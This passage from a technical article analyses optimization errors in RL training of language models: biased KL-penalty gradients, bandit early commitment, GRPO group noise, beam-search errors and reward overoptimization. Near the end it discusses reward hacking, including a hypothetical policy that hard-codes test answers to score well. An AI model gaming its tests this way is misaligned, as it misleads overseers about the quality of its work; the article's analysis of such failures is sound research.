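To enforce the penalty, training needs the gradient of the divergence, and an unbiased value doesn't guarantee an unbiased gradient. Let f(y) be any quantity that the code computes for a response, such as k1 or k3. Its average under the policy is the sum of π(y) f(y) over all responses. The model's weights can affect both factors, so the product rule gives two terms. Using ∇π = π ∇log π,

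$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\nabla f] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f\, \nabla \log \pi]$$

The first term covers changes in the value of f for a given response, and the second covers changes in how often the policy gives that response. A reward doesn't depend on the weights, so its first term is zero and the second is the ordinary policy gradient, but a KL estimate does, so both terms can matter.

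Training software computes gradients by automatic differentiation, which applies the rules of calculus to the code step by step and treats the sampled responses as fixed data. So if the code puts a KL estimate in the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, the software returns only the first term. If the code instead subtracts the estimate from the reward as a fixed number, training uses only the second term. PPO-style training typically puts k1 in the reward, while GRPO puts k3 in the loss.

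For k1, the gradient on a single response is ∇log π, since the reference model doesn't depend on the weights. Its average is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y) = \sum_y \nabla \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

So k1 in the loss has no effect on average, and raising β only adds noise. The whole gradient of the divergence is in the second term, which is what k1 in the reward supplies:

$$\nabla D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\right]$$

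Differentiating k3 gives (1 − r)∇log π. The part without r again averages zero, which leaves

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r\,\nabla \log \pi] = -\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y) = \nabla D(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

This is the gradient of the KL divergence with the two models exchanged. Most papers call this divergence the forward KL and the intended one the reverse KL. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) derives these results and also points out that differentiating k2 gives log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>)∇log π, which is the right gradient, even though k2 is the only one of the three estimators whose value is biased.

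### A two-token example

Suppose the policy chooses between two tokens, A and B. It gives A probability p, and the reference model gives A probability q. The model controls p through a logit z, with p = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), so p changes at a rate of p(1 − p) as z changes. The gradient of the intended divergence with respect to z is

$$p(1-p)\left[\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}\right]$$

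With k3 in the loss, the average gradient is simply p − q. With k1 in the loss, it is p(1 − p) from the draws of A and −p(1 − p) from the draws of B, which cancel. If training has raised p to 0.5 and q is 0.001, the results are:

| Estimator and placement | What its gradient averages to | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward, or k2 in the loss | Gradient of the intended divergence | 1.73 |
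| k3 in the reward | Intended gradient minus the exchanged one | 1.23 |
| k3 in the loss | Gradient of the exchanged divergence | 0.499 |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | 0 |

With k3 in the loss, the pull back toward the reference is less than a third of what it should be. The shortfall grows as the reference model's probability for A, q, falls. If q is one in a million, the correct gradient rises to 3.45, while k3 in the loss gives 0.5. This happens because k3 in the loss multiplies ∇log π by 1 − r, which can never exceed 1, while the correct factor, −log r, has no upper limit. The pull is therefore weakest, relative to the correct gradient, on a response that is now likely under the policy but almost impossible under the reference model.

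The weaker pull changes where training settles. Suppose A earns a reward of 1, B earns nothing, the reference policy gives A a probability q of 0.001, and β is 0.2. The intended optimum weights each option by π<sub>ref</sub> · e<sup>reward/β</sup>, which gives A a probability of 13%. With k3 in the loss, A's probability p settles at 80%, where p(1 − p) = β(p − q). With k1 in the loss, the penalty applies no restraint on average, and A's probability heads toward 100%.

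If A deserves its reward, the overshoot may be harmless or even welcome. But if a reward model overrates A, the policy gives the bad answer 80% of the time instead of 13%. Anyone monitoring the run would see reward rise while quality fell, which usually indicates an error in the objective. They would be right to blame the reward model, but they would miss the coding error that let the policy exploit it so heavily. The logged KL value would not reveal that error, because k3 measures the divergence without bias even when its gradient enforces a different one.

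k3 also acts unevenly across draws, which its average does not show. Suppose the policy reaches p = 0.99 with q still at 0.001. The correct gradient is now 0.11, and k3 in the loss averages 0.99, which looks too strong. But nearly all of that average comes from the 1% of draws that produce B, each of which contributes about 98, while each draw of A contributes 0.01. A batch of 16 draws contains no B about 85% of the time, and in such a batch k3 pulls the policy back about one-seventh as hard as k1 in the reward. Liu and colleagues show that the variance of the factor 1 − r equals the chi-squared divergence between the two models, which can become enormous when the policy gives little probability to responses that the reference model favours.

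Putting k3 in the reward can even push the policy away from the reference model. If the policy gives A a probability of 0.001 and the reference model gives it 0.5, the correct gradient is −0.007, which makes A slightly more common. The gradient from k3 in the reward is +0.49, which makes A even rarer. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) reports that training collapsed with this setting in language-model experiments, and this error in the gradient may help explain why.

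More samples don't remove the bias. Tang and Munos tested this on a policy that chose among 100 options with random rewards, where they could calculate the intended optimum exactly. With correct gradient estimates, raising the number of samples per update from 4 to 64 brought the policy closer to that optimum. With k3 in the loss, the policy leveled off farther away and approached the optimum for the exchanged divergence instead.

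### Early tokens and later consequences

Much training code introduces a second error by computing the penalty separately for each token in a response. Suppose the policy and the reference model are equally likely to open an answer with a block of code, but once the code has begun, the policy writes something that is very improbable under the reference model. A correct penalty would discourage the opening because of what follows it, but a loss computed token by token does not, because both models give the first token the same probability.

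Tang and Munos give the complete gradient for a response of T tokens. Writing π<sub>t</sub> for the probability of token t given the tokens before it,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\sum_{s=t}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_s}{\pi_{\text{ref},s}}\right)\nabla \log \pi_t\right]$$

The inner sum penalizes each token for its own divergence and for all the divergence after it. A loss that applies k2 to each token keeps only the s = t term. Liu and colleagues prove that k2 in the loss and k1 in the reward have the same gradient on average, but their proof treats the whole response as a single action. For code that works token by token, k1 in the reward is safer, provided that each token is also assigned the penalties on later tokens.

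Applying k3 to each token in the loss is even harder to interpret. It averages the exchanged divergence for each token over text the policy wrote, whereas the exchanged divergence for whole responses averages over text from the reference model. Tang and Munos conclude that the result is not part of the gradient of any existing divergence between the two models' complete responses.

### Which libraries, and whether it is a bug

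Tang and Munos warned in June 2025 that such errors might affect TRL, Hugging Face's reinforcement-learning library for language models, and Open Instruct, the code behind the Tülu 3 models. They found the same design in the published pseudocode for GRPO, which several later projects had copied. According to Liu and colleagues, GRPO's designers justified k3 by citing Schulman's point that it is unbiased. k3 is an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence's value, but training uses only the gradient of that estimate.

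Some libraries have since changed or offer a correct option. OpenRLHF has adopted k2 in the loss. Shah and colleagues list the settings that produce k1 in the reward in VeRL, OpenRLHF and SkyRL, and report that Prime-RL seems to have removed its KL loss. Two teams that publish the same formula and use the same library can therefore still train with different penalties if their configuration settings differ.

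Some researchers treat k3 in the loss as a legitimate penalty. It still pulls the policy toward the reference model, and the exchanged divergence, like the intended one, is zero only when the two models match. It could also be useful because it heavily penalizes the policy for abandoning responses that the reference model would give. The two penalties barely differ when the policy is close to the reference model. With p at 0.5 and q at 0.45, the correct gradient is 0.0502 and k3 in the loss gives 0.05. Tang and Munos saw little difference in a language-model run that stayed close to its reference. Liu and colleagues call k3 in the loss a possible choice for a milder constraint late in training, and Shah and colleagues found it stable, though it produced weaker models than k1 in the reward.

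Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* that the average of k3 equals the unnormalized KL divergence, a generalization that also covers distributions whose probabilities don't add up to 1. Because a language model's probabilities do, its unnormalized divergence is the same as the ordinary one. The result therefore confirms that k3 has the right value, which nobody disputed, but doesn't justify differentiating it without the second term.

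Tang and Munos call the practice "a *bug* rather than a design". Their best argument is about the coefficient λ, which should not affect the penalty. Since r − 1 averages zero, −log r + λ(r − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the divergence for every λ, and Schulman set λ to 1 to reduce noise and keep the estimate positive. When the estimate is used in the loss, however, its average gradient is λ times the gradient of the divergence with its arguments swapped. Doubling λ therefore doubles the penalty, and setting it to 0 removes the penalty, though the quantity being estimated stays the same. It is hard to call the penalty deliberate when its strength depends on an optional term for reducing noise.

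Putting k3 in the loss is an optimizer error if the team meant to enforce the usual formula, even if the resulting model is good. A team that wants the exchanged divergence can use k3 this way, say so, and choose β accordingly. The approximation is also less safe in long runs that let the policy move far from its reference. For diffusion language models, which refine a whole text instead of writing it token by token, *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) found k2 to be the only robust choice of the three.

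### Samples from an older policy

Everything so far assumes that the current policy produced the samples. Training often makes several updates from one batch to save time, so most updates use responses from a slightly older policy, π<sub>old</sub>. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that k3 no longer estimates either KL divergence when the tokens come from another source. The standard correction multiplies each sample by an importance weight, w = π/π<sub>old</sub>, which gives more weight to responses that are more likely under the current policy than under the old one.

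PPO and GRPO apply this weight to the reward part of the update. Zhang and colleagues point out that GRPO leaves it off the KL term, and Liu and colleagues report that code with a KL loss commonly does the same. Zhang and colleagues' corrected version uses w · k3. It repairs more than the mismatch between old and new policies, as differentiating the product shows:

$$\nabla(w\,k_3) = w\left(\nabla k_3 + k_3\,\nabla \log \pi\right)$$

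Both terms of the true gradient for that token are now present. This holds even on the first update, when the two policies are identical and w equals 1, as long as the code differentiates through w instead of treating it as a constant.

Without the weight, the average gradient of k1 in the loss is no longer zero but −∇D(π<sub>old</sub> ‖ π), so minimizing k1 drives the policy away from the one that produced the samples. In the two-token example, if the old policy gave A a probability of 0.5 and an update has raised it to 0.6, this term pushes it higher, regardless of the reference model. The unweighted k2 loss also becomes biased, though *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) finds that its bias is generally smaller than that of k1 or k3.

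Applying the correction to whole responses adds noise, because each response's weight is a product of one ratio per token. If the new policy makes each of 1,000 tokens 1% more likely, the weight is about 21,000, compared with about 0.00004 if it makes each one 1% less likely. A few responses can then dominate the update. Shah and colleagues note that practical systems therefore use separate weights for each token or none at all, accepting some bias to reduce the noise.

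## Noisy gradients and early commitment to a poor policy

An unbiased gradient estimate can still lead training to the wrong policy. Its errors normally cancel as samples accumulate, but in reinforcement learning the policy generates its own samples. An early error therefore changes which samples are collected next and can prevent the policy from generating the ones that would have corrected it.

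### A bandit with three arms

The simplest example is a bandit, a problem where a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a reward. Suppose arm A always gives a reward of 1, arm B 0.7 and arm C 0. The policy is a softmax, so each arm has a logit θ and is picked with probability π proportional to e<sup>θ</sup>. All three logits start at zero, so each arm starts with a probability of one third.

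At each step, training draws one arm from the policy and updates from its reward. The natural policy gradient, a variant that measures the size of a step by how much the policy changes, needs to adjust only the logit of the drawn arm:

$$\theta_a \leftarrow \theta_a + \alpha\,\frac{r_a - b}{\pi_a}$$

Let the step size α be 0.5 and the baseline b be 0. Since the policy samples arm a with probability π<sub>a</sub>, the arm's logit rises by an average of αr<sub>a</sub> per step, which is 0.5 for A, 0.35 for B and 0 for C. If training applied these averages exactly, A would reach a probability of 95% after 20 steps.

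Now suppose the first draw happens to be B. Its logit rises by 0.5 × 0.7 / (1/3), or 1.05, which makes B the most likely draw at the next step too. If B keeps coming up, the probabilities change as follows:

| Draws of B in a row | Probability of B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 59% | 21% |
| 2 | 72% | 14% |
| 3 | 81% | 10% |
| 5 | 91% | 5% |
| 10 | 98% | 0.8% |

The chance that training draws B at every step, forever, is about 7%. In those runs the policy becomes ever more certain of B and never draws A, which has the higher reward. The estimate is still unbiased. After ten draws of B, a single draw of A would raise A's logit by about 60 and make A almost certain, but the probability of that draw is below 1% and shrinks with every further draw of B. As with k3 in the KL penalty, the average is correct only because of rare, very large samples that a given run may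 never include.

### Equal variance, different outcomes

Researchers usually reduce gradient noise by subtracting a baseline, and they usually judge a baseline by how much variance it removes. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) showed that this criterion can be misleading. The variance of the estimate is a quadratic function of the baseline, so two baselines equally far above and below the minimum-variance value produce the same variance. The paper compared two such baselines, 0.5 above and 0.5 below that value, on the bandit described earlier, starting from a policy that gave A a probability below 1%.

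All 15 runs reached A with the higher baseline, but some runs with the lower baseline settled on B, as did some with the minimum-variance baseline. Every run moved toward A when the baseline was the policy's average reward, though sometimes slowly.

The difference comes from the sign of r − b. With a low baseline, r − b is positive even for a mediocre reward, so training reinforces whichever arm was drawn. If the baseline lies between 0.7 and 1, drawing B or C lowers that arm's probability and drawing A raises A's, so every possible draw favours A. Chung and colleagues prove that such a baseline leads to A with probability 1 in this bandit, despite its higher variance, while the minimum-variance baseline can lead to the wrong arm with positive probability. Choosing a baseline in this range requires knowing the approximate rewards of the two best arms, which a learner doesn't know at the start.

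These proofs assume a natural gradient, a separate logit for each arm, fixed rewards and samples from the current policy. In the same paper, the experimenters tested an agent on a grid of four rooms, where the best goal was in the farthest room and two lesser goals were closer. They calculated the value of each action exactly, so the only noise came from which actions the agent tried. With the lowest baseline, the agent got stuck on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit.

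Training is guaranteed to converge for any bounded baseline, even with noisy rewards, if it keeps trying every arm by drawing from a separate distribution and reweights the results. This is easy with three arms, but a language model has far too many possible responses for training to keep trying each one.

### How fast a policy can safely commit

*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) turned this behaviour into a general criterion. Suppose training draws the same arm at every step. If the total probability of the other arms shrinks like 1/t<sup>κ</sup> after t steps, then κ is the algorithm's committal rate for that arm. An algorithm that is certain to find the best arm must have a committal rate of at most 1 for every worse arm.

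The threshold is 1 because the chance of drawing the same arm forever is the product of that arm's probabilities at each step. That product stays above zero only if the probabilities of drawing any other arm have a finite sum. Another arm eventually comes up if those probabilities shrink like 1/t, whose sum is infinite, but may never come up if they shrink like 1/t², whose sum is finite.

For the natural gradient, the leftover probability shrinks exponentially and the committal rate is infinite. Mei and colleagues prove that, without a baseline, the natural gradient has a positive probability of settling on any arm, including the worst. Their proof assumes a single state, positive rewards without noise, and samples from the current policy. Drawing a fixed number of arms per step instead of one doesn't remove the problem.

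The plain policy gradient has a committal rate of exactly 1. Its update to the drawn arm includes a factor of 1 − π, so the steps shrink as the policy becomes more certain. In the example above, ten draws of B in a row would raise B's probability to 80% instead of 98%.

There is a price for this caution. Under some further conditions, an algorithm can be certain of finding the best arm only if it converges no faster than 1/t, and a faster one must sometimes fail. Mei and colleagues suggest that this is why PPO and similar methods, which they trace to the natural gradient, give such different results with different random seeds. Their theory doesn't model PPO's clipping, so this is a plausible explanation rather than a proof. It does explain why running several seeds and keeping the best one works. If one run in five fails, five independent runs all fail only 0.03% of the time. (If the runs'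 scores are noisy, however, choosing among them brings back the optimizer's curse.)

Even the plain gradient can stay stuck for a very long time. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proved that it finds the best arm with a small enough constant learning rate. *Small steps no more* (2025) extended the result to any constant rate, with noisy rewards, as long as no two arms have the same average reward. The later paper also simulated a four-armed bandit, for which the earlier theory would have required a rate below about 0.00007. All ten runs converged at rates of 1 and 10. After a million steps, one of the ten runs at a rate of 100 was still stuck, as were three of the ten at a rate of 1,000. The theorem implies that these runs will eventually recover, but they may not do so within a fixed training budget.

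### When the reward barely separates the samples

Training can also stall without sampling noise. In an example from Shang and colleagues, a mediocre response crowds out a rare, excellent one. Exact updates are proportional to each response's advantage, so they also nearly vanish when all the policy's likely responses score about the same, even if the reward ranks them correctly.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) call the spread of these scores the reward variance. It depends on both the reward model and the policy, and differs from the variance of the gradient estimate. They prove that the training time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the reward variance. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. The proof assumes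 exact gradients and infinitesimally small steps.

A second theorem, for policies with a separate logit for each response, compares two reward models. The first ranks every pair of responses correctly but scores them almost equally. The second ranks nearly every pair wrong but gives one good response a much higher score than the rest. Training with the first can take arbitrarily long to reach a given improvement in true quality, while training with the second takes a time that depends on how often the initial policy gives the good response.

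To test this, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models. Each served as R, and another reward model, ArmoRM, served as V, the stand-in for true quality. Five learned from different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from an existing dataset. A sixth gave exactly the same rankings as ArmoRM, but its scores were multiplied by 0.001 on half the prompts. The researchers put all the reward models on the same overall scale.

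The sixth model was perfectly accurate but had a reward variance of only 0.111. The model trained entirely on the policy's own responses had a variance of 0.630, although it ranked only 66% of pairs of the policy's responses correctly. True quality rose much more slowly with the perfectly accurate model than with less accurate ones. In the first epochs, training on an imperfect reward model worked better than training on ArmoRM's scores directly.

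After one epoch, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. Averaging variance with a combined measure of accuracy gave a correlation of 0.94. These correlations come from only a few reward models, one of which was built to separate accuracy from variance. The effect of reward variance also depends on the training method, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which would largely undo a uniform rescaling of a prompt's scores.

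The advantage of the less accurate models was speed. With longer training, the true quality of policies trained on them leveled off sooner and sometimes fell, which is ordinary reward hacking. In another experiment with public reward models, the highest-variance model produced the largest gain in its own reward but not in true quality, because it was inaccurate. High variance in the scores speeds up learning whether or not the scores are right.

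By the definitions used here, slow training with the perfectly accurate model is an optimizer error, since R ranks the responses correctly and the procedure fails to find the best one. Even with the same nearly flat scores, best-of-n would always pick the best of its n responses, because it uses only the ranking.

### Noise in small groups

GRPO estimates its baseline from a handful of responses to the same prompt, so each group's baseline is noisy. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026) note in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* that including a response's own reward in the group average multiplies the expected gradient by (G − 1)/G, where G is the group size. This bias is harmless because it shortens the expected gradient, to three-quarters of its proper length for a group of four, without changing its direction. Averaging only the other responses removes the bias.

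*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler effect, in which the advantages a policy learns from are too low on average for hard prompts and too high for easy ones. If every answer in a group is right, or every answer is wrong, all the advantages are zero, so the policy learns only from mixed groups. On a hard prompt, those are the groups that happened to contain a success. Suppose the policy solves a prompt 10% of the time. In mixed groups of four, the average success rate is 29%. A right answer in such a group gets an average advantage of 0.68, instead of the 0.9 it would get against the true rate, and a wrong one gets −0.28 instead of −0.1.

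Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline is unbiased over all groups, which limits what their result implies. The uniform groups contribute zero gradient, so leaving them out multiplies a prompt's average gradient by a constant. This changes how much each prompt counts but not the direction of its gradient, at least before any division by the standard deviation. Their method gives more weight to hard prompts and improved results on five mathematics benchmarks, but the improvement may come more from that emphasis than from correcting a biased estimate.

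The lost groups do more direct harm. At a success rate of 10%, all the answers are wrong in 66% of groups of four but in only 19% of groups of 16. *DiffGate* (2026) reduced the group size from 16 to 4 with the same training budget, and GRPO's average score fell by 1.9 points across four settings. The drop was 3.3 points for a small model on mathematics, where rewards were sparse.

With graded rewards, a noisy baseline can also reverse the direction of an update. A response that scores 0.5 alongside others scoring 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 is above the group average, so training reinforces it. If the 0.2 had been a 1.0, the same response would fall below the average and training would suppress it. *MC-GRPO* (2026) found these reversals most often in groups of two to four and proposed using the median as the baseline, since a single extreme score affects it less. *CoRPO* (2025) describes the opposite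 case, in which an unluckily low average gives a poor response a positive advantage. This resembles the low baselines that caused early commitment in the bandit. Neither reversal can happen when rewards are only 0 or 1, because a right answer never scores below its group's average and a wrong answer never scores above it.

Larger groups reduce this noise, but under a fixed budget they leave room for fewer prompts. Gong and colleagues give the expected squared error of the gradient for B prompts with G responses each, using the version of the baseline that leaves out a response's own reward:

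$$\frac{c_1}{B} + \frac{c_2}{BG} + \frac{c_3}{BG(G-1)}$$

The first term reflects differences between prompts, the second is the noise that would remain with a perfect baseline, and the third is mainly noise in the baseline. If the total number of responses BG is fixed, the best group size is 1 + √(c<sub>3</sub>/c<sub>1</sub>). For example, if c<sub>3</sub> is 49 times c<sub>1</sub>, the best size is 8. The sum of the first and third terms is 3.4 times as large with groups of 2 as with groups of 8, and 4.3 times as large with groups of 64.

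Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, had concluded that the best size depends only on the training data and the model's architecture. Gong and colleagues found that it also shifts during training, and that adjusting the size gave better models than any fixed size they tried.

A more precise baseline stops helping once groups are large. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) compared groups of 64 and 256 responses with a hybrid that calculated the baseline from 256 responses but updated the model on only 64 of them. The hybrid did no better than groups of 64, while groups of 256 did best. The paper attributes this to broader exploration, though updating on four times as many responses also averages out more of the remaining noise. For small groups, *EBPO* (2026) improves the baseline without extra samples by shrinking each group's average toward the policy's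 overall success rate, much as Smith and Winkler shrink noisy estimates toward a prior. A group whose answers are all wrong then gets a baseline above zero, so training still makes those answers less likely.

Larger groups can also hurt when their members aren't comparable. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) tested groups of 8 to 128 in classical reinforcement-learning environments and found that 8 generally worked best. Episodes in one group could visit quite different states, so differences in reward were a less reliable measure of the policy's quality.

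### When a stuck run looks like reward hacking

In most of these results, training fails to reach the optimum of R, which is not always over-optimization. In the bandit, a run that settles on B raises the average reward from 0.57 to 0.70. If the rewards match what the designers want, the run has improved the policy but not reached the optimum.

Early commitment to a poor policy is easy to mistake for reward hacking when the policy gets stuck on something the reward overrates. Suppose the three arms are programs. A is a complete solution that passes every test, B hard-codes the answers to 70% of the tests, and C is a sound program with one bug that makes it fail every test. Users would value them at 1, 0.2 and 0.5. As training settles on B, the average reward rises from 0.57 to 0.70 while the average value to users falls from 0.57 to 0.20.

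The reward ranks A highest, and a better optimizer would have found A without any change to the tests. A reviewer who saw the model gaming its tests would probably still blame the reward, which does have a flaw, because it ranks B above C. It would be easy to make the same mistake about the agent that ended in a pit on the five-by-five grid. Fixing the tests so that B scores zero might also lead training to A, so a successful repair of the reward doesn't prove that the reward was the only problem.

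## Search experiments with a fixed scoring function

One way to find out how much over-optimization comes from the optimizer is to keep the scoring function fixed and change only the search for high-scoring outputs. This is simplest with a trained model that is not updated further. The scorer always gives the same output the same score, so S equals R, and the search can fail only by missing the outputs with the highest R. The classic experiment of this kind comes from machine translation.

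### Beam search and the empty translation

A neural translation model writes one token at a time. For a source sentence x, the score of a translation y is its log-probability, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}, x)$$

The system should output the translation with the highest score, so this sum is R, and the quality of the translation is V. No system can score every candidate, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more translations of 20 tokens or fewer than there are atoms in the observable universe.

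Beam search, the standard shortcut, keeps a fixed number of unfinished translations, called the beam size. At each step it extends all of them with every token in the vocabulary, scores the results and keeps only the best. It stops when the top candidate ends with an end-of-sentence marker. Beam search with a beam size of 1 is called greedy search.

Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 0.5 as the first word and "A" a probability of 0.4. The best continuation of "The" has a probability of 0.3, so the whole sentence has a probability of 0.15. The best continuation of "A" has a probability of 0.9, which gives 0.36. Greedy search picks "The" and misses the higher-scoring sentence, while beam search with a beam of two finds it. Translation researchers call such a miss a search error, which is an optimizer error in the terms used here. When the model scores a bad translation above a good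 one, they call it a model error, which corresponds to an objective error.

Earlier studies could only approximate the number of search errors, because nobody had a way to find the best-scoring translation. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, introduced an exact search that finds it. Each extra token lowers the total score, since no token has a probability of exactly 1. An unfinished translation that scores below a complete one therefore can't catch up, and the search can drop it. The search starts with the score of beam search's translation as the threshold for dropping others, explores the remaining possibilities one branch at a time, and raises the threshold whenever it finds a complete translation with a higher score.

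They ran it on all 2,169 sentences of an English-German test set from WMT15, a translation competition. BLEU, the quality measure, scores a translation from 0 to 100 based on how many words and phrases it shares with a human one.

| Search | Sentences where it missed the best score | Empty translations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam size 10 | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

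For more than half of the sentences, the model gave the highest probability to an empty translation, which contains only the end marker. If a good translation has 20 tokens and each has a probability of 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of about 0.0008. An end marker with a probability of only 0.001 at the start therefore beats it. Beam search rarely returns the empty translation because ten possible first words usually score above 0.001 and push it out of the beam before the surviving candidates fall below that score. Longer sentences should be affected more, and the highest-scoring translation was indeed empty for almost every source sentence longer than 40 tokens.

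A much wider beam improved the search only slightly. With a beam size of 100, the search took ten times as long as with 10 and still failed to find the highest-scoring translation for 53.6% of sentences. BLEU fell as the beam grew because the translations became too short.

To check whether the problem was specific to one network, Stahlberg and Byrne tested three others, including a highly tuned competition entry. These networks scored the empty translation highest for between 25.8% and 47.7% of sentences. The competition entry had the best BLEU with beam search, the fewest search errors, and the fewest sentences for which the empty translation scored highest.

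Further experiments traced the problem to length. When exact search had to produce a translation as long as beam search's, both scored 37.0 BLEU on the 48% of sentences compared. Beam search's failure to find the highest-scoring translation therefore did no measurable harm among translations of equal length. Banning very short translations wasn't enough, because many of the translations with the highest model scores were then only a third to half as long as the source.

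A common patch divides the score by the sentence's length, which amounts to changing R. On the same subset, this raised exact search from 27.2 to 36.4 BLEU, about the same as beam search's 36.3 with the same patch. But beam search with the original, flawed score did best, at 37.0. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that translation models needed "just the right amount of beam search errors," and they found this highly unsatisfactory.

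### Repairing the score

If model error was the real problem, a better score should make exact search safe. Stahlberg and Kumar (2022), in *Jam or Cream First?*, suspected that the scores were wrong partly because a sentence has many valid translations. A standard model's probabilities must add up to 1, so valid translations have to share that total. If a sentence has 100 equally good translations, even a nearly perfect model can give each no more than 1%. An empty translation with 2% would then score higher than any of them, even though together they have 98%.

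Their method, SCONES, replaces this single distribution with a separate yes-or-no probability for each possible next token. Several continuations can all have a probability near 1. The training loss has two parts:

$$L = L_{+} + \alpha L_{-}$$

The term L₊ rewards the model for accepting the token in the human translation, and L₋ rewards it for rejecting all the others. Some of those other tokens may also be valid, and a small α makes the model less likely to reject them.

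With SCONES at α = 0.2, exact search on German-to-English translation scored 39.1 BLEU, up from 23.7 with the standard model, while beam search hardly changed, going from 39.6 to 39.3. Across six translation directions, exact search trailed beam search by 4.9 to 23.8 points with the standard loss and by only 0.2 to 2.3 with SCONES. Widening the beam reduced search errors most effectively for SCONES with a small α. The standard German-English model still had a search error rate of about 20% with very large beams.

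To test the explanation, Stahlberg and Kumar generated artificial English-like translations with controlled amounts of ambiguity. As ambiguity grew, the results of exact search got much worse for the standard model but declined far less for SCONES at an α of 0.2. This supports their account, with one caveat. At the higher ambiguity levels, the search hit its computing limit on about a quarter of the sentences for SCONES, compared with at most 5.3% on the real language pairs.

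The repair involved a trade-off, because the α values that gave the best translations with greedy search lay between 0.5 and 1.0, and with α near 1 exact search was about as bad as before. A team that only uses a narrow beam might reasonably prefer a scoring function that ranks a poor translation highest, provided its search never finds that translation.

### One reward model, two optimizers

Language models that follow instructions are usually scored by a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the best-known comparison of two ways to optimize against one, best-of-n and PPO. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judges and labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers used most of these pairs to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against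 each proxy with both methods and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy's score is R, and the gold model's score is V.

They measured how far optimization had moved the policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gold score, counted from zero for the initial policy, followed a different curve for each method:

$$V_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad V_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

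The constants α and β are fitted separately for each method and have nothing to do with the α of SCONES or the coefficient of a KL penalty. Roughly, α describes how fast quality improves at first and β how fast the improvement erodes. Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks:

$$d^{*}_{\text{best-of-}n} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad d^{*}_{\text{RL}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

The formulas differ past the peak. Best-of-n has lost all its gain by twice the peak distance. Reinforcement learning still has 61% of its peak gain there and loses the rest by about 2.7 times the peak distance.

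Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, where the KL divergence is about 6. The curve then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, where the divergence is about 10. (For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows slowly.) The reinforcement-learning curve can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite, but alternatives fitted worse.

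Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare optimizers, so the two curves don't prove that over-optimization depends mostly on the optimizer. Reinforcement learning can change a policy in ways that increase d without affecting either reward model's score. It also used far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so equal distances don't mean equal amounts of optimization.

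The two methods looked much more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score instead. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in the proxy score to match best-of-n's gold score, but later reached a higher peak gold score. So the optimizer makes some difference even at the same R. This is possible because policies with the same average score can produce very different responses. Suppose a reward model is accurate up to a score of 1.5 and badly wrong above it. A policy whose responses all score 1 has the same average as one whose responses score 0 half the time and 2 the other half, but only the second policy produces responses that the reward model badly misjudges.

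Two other results suggest that the reward model is the main cause. Best-of-n uses no gradients, so noisy or biased gradient estimates can't explain why its gold score falls. For both methods, β shrank steadily as the proxy reward models grew, so a better scorer delayed the damage. Making the policy larger had little effect, as policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at nearly the same divergence.

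Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy score can't explain the decline either, because it would only slow the rise in the gold score. Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For instance, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher and keep doing so when they are absurdly long.

In these experiments, a KL penalty didn't improve the gold score attainable at a given divergence. It worked like stopping training early, though the researchers suspected that other training settings could change this. They mostly used default PPO settings and tested only two policy sizes. The gold model is also a substitute for human judgement. In the published version, Gao and colleagues add that the method gives only a lower bound on over-optimization, and that it underestimates more when the proxy is nearly as large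 as the gold model.

### A sampler that distrusts high scores

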